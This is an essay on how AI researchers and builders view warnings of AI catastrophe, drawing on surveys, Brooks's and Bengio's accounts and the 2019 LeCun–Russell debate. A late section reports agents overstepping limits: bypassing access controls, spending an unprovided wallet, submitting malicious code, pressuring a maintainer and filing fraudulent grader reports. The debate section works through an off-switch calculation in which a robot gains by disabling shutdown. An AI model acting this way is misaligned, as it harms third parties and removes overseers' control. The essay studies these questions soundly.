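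A 2023 experiment by Karger and colleagues makes that worry more serious. They gave people examples of unlikely events, such as being killed by lightning (a 1-in-300,000 chance), and asked for the probability of extinction in the form "1 in X". The answers were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those to an ordinary question. A drop of that size would turn 5% into about one in 20 million.

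AI Impacts replies that, as far as Grace knows, only one study has found this effect. Grace also points out that a person who believed in a one-in-a-million chance would type 0% or 1%, and that many respondents gave 10% or much more. This argument is persuasive for the people who typed 20% or 50%, who surely did not mean "almost impossible", but less so for those who typed 5%, since some of them may just have wanted a number that sounded small. Asking AI researchers to answer in the "1 in X" format would help settle the matter.

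The organisers have their own concern about the question, which included "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" to cover futures about as bad as extinction in which some people survive. As a result, nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to everyone dying. AI Impacts suspects the share is low, partly because some respondents wrote in to mention other disasters. A researcher could therefore answer 10%, be counted in a headline about extinction, and still agree with Marcus that AI will not kill every human.

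### The survey that found 3%

In June and July 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) invited 99,516 authors of recent AI papers to take a survey, and analysed 4,260 responses for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). The survey asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" rather than asking for probabilities. Only 3% named existential risk.

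The team's research centre, the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, took this as evidence that researchers are not worried about extinction, in a piece titled *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*.

A small share of answers naming a risk doesn't show that researchers are unconcerned about it. The team sorted the answers into 51 categories, and even the most common worry, malicious use, accounted for only 10.6%. Job losses accounted for 7.1%, bias for 4.5% and privacy for 4.0%, and few people would conclude that AI researchers are unconcerned about all three. Another 4.0% named alignment and control, which the team counted separately from existential risk. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% could still name misuse as their biggest worry, particularly if they expect misuse to be the cause.

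The survey does show that extinction was rarely researchers' main concern in mid-2024. It also comes closer than the AI Impacts series to recording the complaint that people exaggerate. About 5% of respondents worried most about hype and another 5% about public misunderstanding of AI. Each group was larger than the one most worried about existential risk. One person who named hype complained that people either oversell AI or treat it as evil, "as if we lived in a sci-fi movie". But some of these respondents were objecting to inflated promises, not warnings, so we can't count them all as thinking the risks are overstated.

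O'Donovan and colleagues think AI Impacts asks the wrong kind of question. They think its survey treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, and that asking for a probability hides how uncertain and varied researchers' opinions are. AI Impacts thinks the UCL survey has weaker methods, and gives that survey's response rate as 4%, compared with 15% for its own.

The UCL paper gives a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. Of the 99,516 people invited, 7,595 started it, 5,318 finished it (5.3%), and the analysis included 4,260 (4.3%). The AI Impacts survey had a higher response rate than any of these, but the UCL team invited a wider range of people, including scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. Neither survey sampled AI researchers in general, because nobody has a list of them to sample from.

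### Safety leaders, and what colleagues think of each other

In a February 2026 survey of 59 people who lead work on AI safety, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, five times the usual median among AI researchers. Part of the gap must be a selection effect, since people who think the danger is tiny seldom make a career of reducing it. The gap doesn't show whether the leaders know something that other researchers don't. But with estimates this far apart, a researcher who says 5% can feel that prominent safety people exaggerate, while those people feel that the researcher has not taken the problem seriously.

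Researchers may also misjudge each other. A 2022 survey asked people who work on language technology, the field that produced today's chatbots, whether AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Improve the News' *Survey* says 36% of researchers "feared" such a catastrophe, but they only agreed that it was plausible, and a person can find something plausible and still think it very unlikely.

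Respondents to the 2022 survey also guessed how their colleagues would answer. They greatly overestimated how many believed that simply making models larger would solve the field's practical problems. This is a reason to distrust anyone's impression of what "everyone in the field" thinks about catastrophe, though it doesn't show whether people overestimate or underestimate their colleagues' concern. Much has also happened since 2022, when most people had never used a chatbot based on a large language model.

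### Researchers and the public

The evidence suggests that people who build AI see much the same dangers as the public does but expect far larger benefits. If they thought the dangers were mostly imaginary, we would expect them to see fewer than the public does.

O'Donovan and colleagues compared their respondents with people in a 2023 survey by Britain's Office for National Statistics. Among the researchers, 87% thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks, compared with 57% of the British public. Only 9% of researchers thought the risks were greater, compared with 28% of the public. Less than 1% of researchers thought AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. Both groups chose disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime as the top three harms. The comparison is rough, because the researchers came from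 92 countries and answered a year later, but the British researchers in the sample did not differ much from the rest.

Bao and colleagues found a similar pattern among 2,352 AI scientists, according to the UCL paper. The largest group, 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public. Another 21% were simply positive about AI, compared with 4% of the public. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, about 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

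American experts are optimistic too. In the second half of 2024, Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 1,013 of them, drawn from authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences. It found that 56% expected AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. But the experts, like the public, wanted more regulation. Someone who is optimistic about AI but wants it regulated more tightly is hard to place on either side of the dispute.

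By late 2026, the American public and AI researchers seemed closer in their views on the pace of AI development. In September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported a poll in which Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In October, Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported another national poll, in which eight in ten people also wanted AI kept under human control. In November, more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development, according to Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026).

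That last result is the most recent evidence of researchers' views, and it suggests that only a minority are content with the present pace. It doesn't show how likely they think a catastrophe is. A researcher might want a slowdown because of jobs or cyberattacks, or to let the law catch up, and still think talk of extinction is overblown.

### The builders whom surveys miss

Nearly all of these figures come from people who publish papers. In the UCL survey, 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations, and Alexander describes those in the 2024 AI Impacts round as mostly academics with no company affiliation. An engineer who adapts a model for a hospital, maintains a company's chatbot or manages a cluster of AI chips may never write a paper, and so would not be invited. Such engineers probably far outnumber conference authors, and many readers imagine them when they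 hear that "those who build AI" aren't worried.

Surveys provide limited evidence about researchers who work in companies. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, industry and academic respondents both had medians of at least 5% on the extinction questions. That counts against the idea that company researchers don't see the danger, although the two groups could still differ considerably. Tech Brew (2025) reports a difference between the two groups in the UCL survey, but on copyright. About 25% of industry respondents thought AI companies should be free to train on any publicly available data, compared with 20% of the British public, and academics were closer to the public.

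Frontier companies are even harder to survey from outside. *Pacing the Frontier*, the July letter from their employees, has grown to 1,386 signatures since its first day, but that total doesn't show what share of the staff is worried.

There is very little evidence about the views of engineers who deploy and run AI systems. One survey separated engineers from AI researchers and safety researchers, but only about 110 people replied in all, roughly a tenth of those invited, and the organiser had found most of the candidates through conference papers. A better survey would find engineers through payrolls or professional registers. It would also ask whether the warnings are overstated, which the large surveys did not, and have respondents say which warnings they mean.

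## What in the work of building AI makes the warnings look exaggerated?

No large survey covers the engineers who deploy and run AI systems, but several prominent builders have said that their work makes the warnings seem exaggerated. They watch AI systems fail every day, and they know how much work it takes to turn an impressive demonstration into a product that customers can rely on. Many remember earlier predictions of thinking machines that did not come true. They are also used to finding and fixing faults, and they expect to keep doing so.

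In July 2017 Elon Musk called AI the biggest risk that civilisation faced and urged governments to regulate it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks responded two days later at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Axios' *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation* quotes him as saying that the people giving such warnings "don't work in artificial intelligence themselves" and that builders "know how hard it is to get anything to work at product level". Tye Brady, chief technologist at Amazon Robotics, added that people would always be in charge of their technology.

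Brooks was wrong about who was worried, since Stuart Russell, an AI researcher, was worried too. But Brooks's remark about products could explain why Musk, Hawking and Gates were more frightened than most engineers. People who have never had to make an AI system work may overestimate what it can do.

### One good performance

Brooks (2017) developed this idea two months later in an essay on seven habits of thought that lead to bad predictions about AI. One is inferring broad competence from a single good performance. This inference usually works with people. A stranger who gives you clear directions in your language can probably also explain how to pay for the bus.

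A person who does a task well usually has related knowledge too, but assuming the same of AI in 2017 was badly wrong. Brooks imagined a program that correctly labels a photograph "people playing Frisbee in a park". A person who could do that would also know what shape a Frisbee is, roughly how far it can be thrown, and that it isn't edible. The program had none of this knowledge and could only label more pictures. So anyone who read that a computer could describe photographs, or had beaten a champion at Go, was likely to imagine a far more capable machine than the one its engineers knew. Brooks thought researchers made this worse by saying that programs "learn", "plan" or "understand", because they meant something much narrower than readers would assume.

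Brooks also distrusted predictions that extend a trend. When he ran a large laboratory at MIT, he used to show sponsors that the storage in a $400 iPod had doubled every year, from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 in 2007. If the trend had continued, an iPod in 2017 would have held about 160,000 gigabytes. The best iPhone that year held 256, because customers stopped paying for more space once their music fitted. Brooks saw even less reason to expect steady growth in AI, where deep learning had taken 30 years to succeed and nobody had predicted that it would.

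Even when a technology works, it spreads slowly. Brooks pointed out that new factories still ran on controllers designed to imitate the electrical relays of the 1960s. A German team's van drove itself for 20 kilometres on a public motorway in 1987, and 30 years later driverless cars were still not in general use. Brooks wrote that long before anyone built a superintelligent machine that wanted to destroy humanity, there would be less intelligent belligerent machines, and before those some "really grumpy" ones. People would therefore have time to adapt, changing the machines and the world around them as they went along.

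Human-like AI may still be possible. Brooks wrote that he would never have gone into the field if he had thought it impossible. He disagreed with the warnings about how soon such machines would come and how much they would surprise people.

Andrew Ng, a leading deep learning researcher who was then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, had made the point about timing in 2015, when he said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. Nobody has set foot on Mars, so anyone planning for crowding there would neglect real problems and know too little about Martian cities to plan well.

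The comparison also depends on AI's dangers growing slowly and visibly, as overpopulation on Mars would, which would leave plenty of time to act. Someone who expects AI to improve quickly, or who thinks making it safe will take decades of research, has no reason to accept the comparison.

### What did researchers think worried people had misunderstood?

Other researchers gave similar reasons in 2016. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) includes a question about how far people's concerns about future AI risks came from misunderstandings of AI research. It went to only some of the survey's respondents, and 118 answered. Of those, 74 also described the misunderstandings they thought most important. AI Impacts sorted their answers into categories, and one answer could fall into several. The most common were:

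| What worried people get wrong | Answers (out of 74) |
|---|---|
| They underestimate how far away general AI is at the current rate of progress | 13 |
| They think AI will control people or come into conflict with them | 11 |
| They overestimate current AI in some other way | 10 |
| They underestimate the distance to general, open-ended tasks | 9 |
| They expect AI to make humans obsolete | 7 |
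| They are too influenced by fiction | 7 |
| They expect AI to be human-like or sentient | 6 |

Only two respondents thought people overestimated the distance to powerful AI.

Grace (2017) thought that the three categories about the state of the technology expressed a single view. On this view, AI could do a few impressive things but often failed at slight variations on them, and nobody knew how to make it general. Even building a machine that could live successfully as a rat seemed wildly ambitious. This is essentially Brooks's argument about performance and competence.

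Grace took the criticism seriously, reasoning that it would be astonishing to know more about the state of the art than the people who produced it, and tentatively concluded that general AI was probably further off than it had seemed. The answers about conflict and obsolescence were less persuasive because they concerned AI's effects on society, which social scientists had not settled and on which AI researchers had no special authority.

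But Grace also suspected that the researchers had misunderstood the disagreement. Many of them assumed that nobody should worry about something decades before it was likely to happen, so they supposed that anyone worried about AI expected it to become dangerous soon. Someone who expected dangerous AI in 2060 might worry now because they thought preparing for it would take 40 years. Explaining how primitive current systems were would not address that worry.

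The question was also very broad. As Grace noted, "people's concerns" covered both Russell's technical arguments and newspaper stories about killer robots. A researcher could think most public fears were confused and still be worried. In the same survey, nearly half of the researchers wanted the field to do more work on AI safety, and only 11% thought safety already had too high a priority.

### Memories of failed predictions

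According to Brooks, people overestimated AI in the 1960s, in the 1980s and again in 2017. David Krueger argues in *Facing ai extinction*, a 2023 *New Scientist* article, that such disappointments changed which questions researchers asked. By 2012, after several rounds of hype, most had stopped asking "what if we succeed at replicating human intelligence?" and had turned to narrower goals such as driverless cars. When people outside the field raised the question again, he says, researchers were too quick to dismiss them as ignorant and their fears as science fiction.

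Krueger, an AI researcher, once assumed that colleagues must have good reasons for not worrying about extinction. After ten years in the field, Krueger concluded that the main reasons were cultural and historical.

The habit of ignoring grand predictions made sense for half a century. A researcher who ignored them and worked on speech recognition would have been right about the predictions and would have got more done. But people who stop asking a question also stop collecting evidence about it. If Krueger is right, many researchers inherited their lack of concern from their teachers, so it was weak evidence about the risk.

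Krueger's explanation doesn't fit every doubter. Brooks went into robotics to build machines that behave like living beings, and he thought about success for decades before concluding that it was far away. Krueger's explanation also rests on personal experience of the field, not a study. But one of the field's most eminent members has described in detail a change of mind that fits the explanation quite well.

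### How Bengio changed his mind

Bengio writes in the essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023) that for most of his research career, which began in 1986, he did not think about how people might misuse his work, because the results "seemed so far from human capabilities". When companies took up deep learning, he began to think more about its effects on society, but he concentrated on the good it could do. He worked on drug discovery and climate change, and supported rules against discrimination and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

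Bengio read a draft of Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* and understood its argument about losing control of AI, but he still believed that AI research was on a good path. He thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away and that society would gain a great deal long before it arrived. It also seemed too early to design safety measures, since human-level AI would probably work quite differently from anything in his laboratory. He was glad that some people studied safety, but he carried on with his own work, "somehow looking the other way".

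When OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Bengio's first reaction was "to look for its failures". The chatbot sometimes gave incoherent answers, which suggested that it was still far from deliberate reasoning, the ability he had spent years trying to give neural networks. But over the next month or two he became more and more impressed by everything else it could do. It had largely mastered language, which he had not expected, and most of the time it at least appeared to reason.

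Then GPT-4 came out and reasoned noticeably better, although Bengio thought its makers had probably changed little except the amount of computing power and data. He had also spent more than two years working on a method that might supply some of what was still missing. He cut his estimate of the time until human-level AI from "decades to centuries" to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

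A shorter timescale made the rest of the argument harder for Bengio to dismiss. He signed an open letter asking for more caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4. He read more about AI safety and concluded that he and his colleagues were racing to build AI agents that nobody yet knew how to make controllable.

Accepting this was painful for Bengio because it meant asking whether his life's work was doing harm. He wrote that most people want to see themselves as good, and that a scientist's motivation depends partly on that self-image. People naturally push away the thought that their work may be doing harm, or take comfort in reassuring arguments. Bengio often thought of his 20-month-old grandchild, and on some days he wished he could go back to not thinking about the danger. But he objected to a BBC headline that said he felt "lost" over his life's work, because he had never told anyone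 that.

Bengio's story suggests one way that seeing AI fail every day can mislead the people who build it. Anyone who looks for failures will find them in the best systems of 2026, as they would have in the best systems of 2017, so finding one shows little about how fast AI is improving. Bengio changed his estimate when he began comparing ChatGPT with what he had expected, and GPT-4 with ChatGPT.

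The part about self-image is harder to assess. Bengio is describing his own motives from memory, after changing sides. LeCun had a similar career and saw the same chatbots but did not change his mind. Bengio's essay can't show whether this was because of self-image or a different judgement of the evidence, and he doesn't claim that it can. He warned that people on both sides, including himself, were open to bias, and he criticised certainty of doom as well as dismissing other people's fears as science fiction.

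### How well have builders' expectations held up?

Working with an AI system every day teaches people a lot about what it can't do, but much less about what the next system won't be able to do. In 2017 Brooks wrote that no program could understand a page of computer code as well as a student could after a month of classes, and that this was a long way from AI that was better than humans at writing AI. AI covered much of that distance in nine years. Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code, and an ordinary chatbot can answer all of Brooks's questions about the Frisbee.

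*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of results. The forecasters included AI experts, company leaders, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, but a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate.

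AI's progress in mathematics surprised nearly everyone. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and the median answer was about 2054. Less than two years later, in November 2026, a proof made with AI settled one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who had predicted a breakthrough of this kind, and Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy". Todd had given such a breakthrough a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

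So experience helped, since the experts beat the superforecasters, but the experts still made large errors. Most forecasters expected too little of AI in these 18 months, the opposite of the error Brooks warned about in 2017.

Todd is not a neutral judge, because in March 2025 he had argued that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, and the results suit that view. But he scored his own forecasts too, and the worst of them were also much too slow. Eighteen months is a short time, and progress could slow down again. The scores also don't directly measure danger, so a researcher whose forecast about mathematics was 28 years off might still be right that AI will not kill anyone.

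The cautious forecasters did well at predicting the use of AI, as opposed to its abilities. Most of them expected no large effect on employment or national income by late 2026, and there has been none. At the end of 2025, people were using AI for 5.7% of work tasks, which was above the typical forecast of 4% but still a small share. Events had moved at only 70–90% of the speed predicted in *AI 2027*, a scenario of exceptionally fast progress, according to its own team.

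Brooks was largely right that the economy would change slowly. That is reassuring about machines that must replace the equipment in every factory before they can do harm, which will take decades, but less reassuring about an AI agent that breaks into other people's computers, because it can use the equipment that is already there.

### Why engineers look at the worst answers

Builders can also point to good recent evidence that AI remains unreliable. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The researchers, who work at Google, grouped the questions into sets of four close variants to see whether a model that answered one correctly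 could also answer the others.

On a single attempt, the five best models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and close variants, the average fell to 85.8%. Weaker models were far less consistent. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text.

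Models fail less often in ordinary use than these results suggest, because the team built each set from a question that at least one model had already got wrong, and kept only the sets on which a failure would look absurd. But the results show why an engineer may be unimpressed by news of a major mathematical proof. The paper mentions AI's work on the Riemann hypothesis and on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and shows that models able to work at that level can miscount mugs.

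Small error rates matter a great deal in a product. Suppose an automated process has 100 steps, each with a 97% chance of success, and nothing catches the errors. The process will succeed only about 5% of the time (0.97^100). Agents can now finish long tasks partly because they notice and correct many of their own mistakes, but an engineer still has to worry about the ones they miss.

Brooks's rule about performance and competence still holds. Success at one task is a poor guide to a machine's other abilities, but so is failure. A model that can't count mugs may still find security flaws that people have missed.

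An engineer and a safety researcher can also look at the same results and reasonably care about different ones. The best models in the Google study always succeeded at least once when given several attempts. That isn't good enough for a product, because customers need it to work every time. But someone attacking a computer network may need only one success and may lose almost nothing when an attempt fails. People who judge AI by its reliability as a product will tend to underrate such dangers.

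### What people who run agents see now

In 2017 operators of AI systems mostly saw them fail because they could do too little, but in 2026 operators of AI agents also see them succeed in ways that nobody authorised. The best-known case was the break-in at Hugging Face. Two months later OpenAI began to publish others, starting with six reports released with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) puts the total at 19 by 16 October.

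In one case, an agent doing a research task wanted data on hospital beds from a government website. The site refused its request, so the agent found a way round the access controls and downloaded 24 years of records. In another, an agent found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and used the money to complete its task. In the reasoning they wrote while working, both agents questioned whether they were doing something wrong, and the second decided that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

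Brooks had argued that no machine could be clever enough to subvert human society without understanding the problems it was causing for people. He may be right, but a machine can understand a rule without following it, as these agents did when they raised the objection themselves and then carried on.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had a more serious case in July 2026. During a cybersecurity test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer (AISI, 2026). The attempt caused no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model was running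 without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its general-release models.

The institute's researchers then recreated the test in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often decided its targets were simulated people and gave bad reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Mythos 5 behaved worst, but models from other companies behaved similarly.

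Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that, after finding four incidents in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems, the company searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no others as serious. Most of those models had no opportunity to break into anything, so four in 481 million understates how often models do so when they can. Anthropic found the first three incidents among roughly 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests in which it thought Claude might have had internet access, or about one in 47,000. The British institute's rate was about one in five, with a newer model and open access to the internet. An engineer who has never seen an agent misbehave may have worked only with agents that had little chance to.

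Builders who trust in fixing faults can reasonably say that some of this evidence supports them. The agents were pursuing tasks people had given them, and they did limited damage. They look rather like the grumpy machines that Brooks expected first. The companies and the institute also responded as good engineers would. OpenAI, for example, cut off its models' access to the live internet during training and testing and extended its monitoring.

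But engineers can fix only the faults they notice, and they noticed many of these late. The four incidents that OpenAI disclosed in mid-October had happened in June, and the company did not learn of three of them until August or September. The AI model that OpenAI used as an automated grader for the hospital-data task had marked some of the agent's answers correct. If a grader rewards an agent for getting round a barrier, training makes the agent more likely to do it again. In October OpenAI caught one of its graders trying to upload fraudulent reports of its own. Anthropic's first search missed a January break-in, which the company found in August while gathering records for an outside evaluator.

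## Why does the same argument convince one side and not the other?

When a builder and a safety researcher read the same report of an AI agent breaking into somebody's computers, the builder can see a fault that engineers found and fixed, while the researcher sees a small, early case of what theory had predicted. They disagree partly because they accept different kinds of argument, as they did before such agents existed.

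*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019) reproduces the clearest record of this, a Facebook thread from September 2019. LeCun, then at Facebook, had posted "Don't Fear the Terminator", an article he wrote for *Scientific American* with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. They argued that people overestimate the danger of an accidental AI takeover by confusing intelligence with a drive to dominate, which humans got from evolution and which nobody has to build into a machine.

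A reader, Elliot Olds, answered with instrumental convergence, arguing that an AI trying to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist being switched off, because it would then make less, and would seek power to make more. Stuart Russell went further and offered a proof.

### The coffee robot

Russell described a simple Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent chooses actions, moves between situations and collects rewards. The agent is a robot rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. Russell pointed out that the best plan for fetching the coffee includes pressing the button, although nobody gave the robot hatred, a love of power or a survival instinct.

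Russell gave no figures, so the ones here are illustrative, and they describe a milder robot that can only disable its own off switch. Suppose that delivering the coffee is worth 1, that there is a 0.1 probability that someone will switch the robot off first, and that disabling the switch takes time and effort worth 0.01. If the robot leaves the switch alone, it can expect 0.9 × 1 = 0.90. If it disables the switch, it gets 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, so disabling the switch is the better plan.

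In this model, the robot does better to disable the switch whenever the probability of being switched off is greater than the fraction of the coffee's value it loses by doing so. If that probability were 0.005, the robot would do better to leave the switch alone, since the expected value of doing so would be 0.995 rather than 0.99. Russell said the robot would press its button "however small" the chance of being switched off, which is true only if pressing it loses none of the coffee's value. The correction is small, since at a 10% chance of being switched off, disabling the switch remains worthwhile until it loses a tenth of that value.

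Nobody in the thread found an error in this mathematics. It refutes the idea that a machine would resist being switched off only if it had a built-in urge to survive, but it can't show that anyone will build a machine with rewards like these.

Zador objected that killing people would be a poor plan for any robot that was not all-powerful, because people would retaliate or build other robots to protect themselves. In the example, a 20% chance that people will catch the robot tampering and stop it lowers the payoff from disabling the switch to 0.8 − 0.01 = 0.79, so the robot should leave the switch alone. Russell replied sarcastically that 2 + 2 would not be 4 if one of the 2s were a 3. He was right that Zador had changed the problem, but the change was fair because the question was what real robots would do. But Zador's version is reassuring only if people can catch and stop the machine, which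 is least certain when the machine is far more capable than they are.

### Why would anyone leave out the brakes?

LeCun said he understood the argument perfectly well but thought it applied only to a fantasy world in which people were clever enough to build a superintelligent machine and stupid enough to give it "moronic objectives with no safeguards". To him, it was like warning that cars without brakes would kill people.

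He proposed several remedies. He said the robot would have no reason to protect itself once it had delivered the coffee, and designers could include safeguards in its objective and add more if it misbehaved in ways they had not foreseen. He also argued that any machine could be physically attacked, and that a second machine designed solely to stop the first would win if the two had similar computing power, because specialised machines always beat general ones.

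One easy safeguard in the example is to make the robot lose 10 for touching the switch. Disabling it then yields −9.01, so the robot leaves it alone. But suppose the robot could also lock the kitchen door, which loses it 0.02, so that nobody could reach the switch. The penalty doesn't cover doors, so this plan yields 0.98, and the robot again does better by escaping human control. Richard Mallah, another participant, said more generally that there are too many such exceptions to write them all into an objective, and that companies have strong reasons to sell AI before they have made it safe enough.

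LeCun expected designers to correct a machine's objective as problems appeared, not to anticipate every problem. He compared this to parents teaching children and governments amending laws, and thought it would be far easier with machines because engineers can alter them directly. He gave the example of his employer, Facebook, which had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier.

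Russell answered that this "makes my point for me". Facebook's platform was not especially intelligent, but it reached billions of people for hours every day, and capable engineers had still given it the wrong objective.

The Facebook case supports both Russell, who said that people who are not stupid choose bad objectives for powerful systems, and LeCun, who said that they can replace those objectives afterwards. But the algorithm could not stop Facebook's engineers from changing it, and LeCun recognised that this was the important difference. Towards the end of the thread, he listed what he thought everyone could accept: nobody can predict all the effects of an objective, so people must be able to update it, and must do so when it causes harm. He thought the remaining disagreement was about the risk of accidentally building a system powerful enough to threaten humanity, with a bad objective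 that people could not modify.

That is an empirical question, though the coffee calculation is relevant to it. If a person changes the robot's objective from fetching coffee to washing up, the robot will fetch less coffee. Preventing the change therefore serves its present objective, for the same reason that disabling the switch does.

LeCun also suggested that one AI system could set the objectives of another. He compared this to a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces images and a second, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. Bengio replied that networks used as judges in this way tend to be biased, and that a network trained against a fixed discriminator ends up repeating the same output. This was one of the few times anyone in the thread appealed to experimental results that both sides knew. OpenAI's recent trouble with its automated graders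 suggests that Bengio was right to be cautious.

Another of LeCun's replies has become less convincing. He said that essentially no AI system was autonomous, and that until somebody had at least the beginnings of a design for one, the debate amounted to "arguing about the sex of angels". People now give AI agents a task and let them work out how to do it.

Bengio, who was trying to keep the discussion civil, wondered whether the two sides differed mainly in how much risk they would accept. Perhaps LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem and Russell was not. Neither side had given a number, so this was a guess. If he was right, more evidence about AI would not have helped them agree. A 0.1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths, and no experiment can show whether the benefits justify that risk.

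Russell wanted a different kind of safeguard, which was to build machines that are uncertain about what people want. He saw no hope of working out the right values in advance and installing them. He also wanted to abandon what he called the standard model of AI, in which a machine pursues a fixed objective that it treats as fully known.

Suppose the coffee robot expects people to reach for the switch only when something is wrong, such as a child standing in its path. Carrying on would then be worth −5. Leaving the switch alone still yields 0.90, but disabling it now yields 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) − 0.01 = 0.39. The robot does better with the switch working, because the person may know something that it doesn't. This result is as sound as the original one and depends just as much on its assumptions. If the robot came to believe that people usually switched it off by mistake, it would again have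 a reason to disable the switch.

### What should they have argued about?

Alex Turner, a safety researcher whom McLean later interviewed, had spent that summer trying to prove that instrumental convergence exists. He reviewed the debate more than a year later, often agreeing with Russell and Bengio but calling the whole exchange "really, really confused". Russell had described one objective for which disabling people was the best plan, and LeCun had replied that nobody would choose that objective. Both claims could be true. Turner thought they should have debated how likely it is, given the machine's surroundings and the range of objectives it might have, that seeking power is the best plan, or that training will produce a machine that seeks it.

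Suppose a robot has four possible outcomes, one if someone switches it off and three if it stays on, and we assign a reward to each at random. In three cases out of four, the best outcome requires the robot to stay on. Most of these objectives therefore favour survival, although none of them includes it as a goal. Turner published more general results of this kind that December.

Turner accepted that LeCun and Zador had a point, since designers don't choose a machine's objectives at random. LeCun had also asked why orangutans don't try to dominate others if the pull towards power is so strong. Turner thought this example could not support LeCun's general conclusion, but could show that fairly intelligent agents without much drive for power are possible, so designers might manage to build one.

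Turner later came to doubt an assumption behind the whole discussion, that the reward used in training tells us what a system's goal will be. Each reward changes the system a little, and the system may end up pursuing something else. The coffee calculation finds the best plan for a given reward, but finding out what a trained robot would do requires training one.

*Fetch The Coffee!* (2019), a response to the debate, makes LeCun's case better than he did. It describes a robot vacuum cleaner with a cup holder, built only to bring coffee, which might scald someone but will not take over the world. It contrasts this with a general-purpose servant that understands requests in ordinary language. To fetch coffee properly, the servant must work out whose coffee it is, how much to bring, whether to wait for the other guests, and that a photograph of a cup will not do. A machine that can work all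 of that out from general principles would presumably also work out that it must not kill anyone on the way. Building a machine clever enough to be dangerous may therefore provide some of the safeguards as well.

Several readers replied that the servant could know exactly what people wanted and still pursue something slightly different. One imagined a robot that learned from human ratings. It would learn to avoid spilling coffee because its training included spills, but that training might never have included a situation where hurting somebody saved time.

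Experience since 2019 partly supports both views. Language models usually understand what a user means, as this defence of LeCun predicted, but the agents that misbehaved in 2026 show that a system can understand what a user means and still fail to act with restraint.

### Measured trends and thought experiments

LeCun expected engineers to solve problems as they arose, while Russell wanted a theory that would rule out the worst ones beforehand. One reader of the debate suspected that LeCun's career had taught him to distrust people who insist on theory. Most machine learning researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years despite good evidence that they worked, and LeCun blamed that kind of insistence. He was right about neural networks, but this is limited evidence about safety, because a researcher whose experiment fails has usually lost only some time and can try again.

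Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, described a similar split in *More Is Different for AI* (2022). People who take what he calls the "Engineering" approach start from existing systems and look for problems that are already serious or likely to get worse. Those who take the "Philosophy" approach think about the limit of very advanced systems and will consider thought experiments about things no current system could do, such as Bostrom's story of an AI that turns everything into paperclips.

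Engineers and philosophers can agree that a problem exists but have different reasons for believing it. Both expect bad objectives to cause more trouble as AI improves, the engineers because of cases such as Facebook's recommendations and the philosophers because of arguments like those in *Superintelligence*. They can also disagree about which problems will last. An engineer may regard a self-driving car's mistakes on unfamiliar roads as a central safety problem, while a philosopher may expect more data to fix them and worry more about tasks for which humans cannot provide the right data even in principle.

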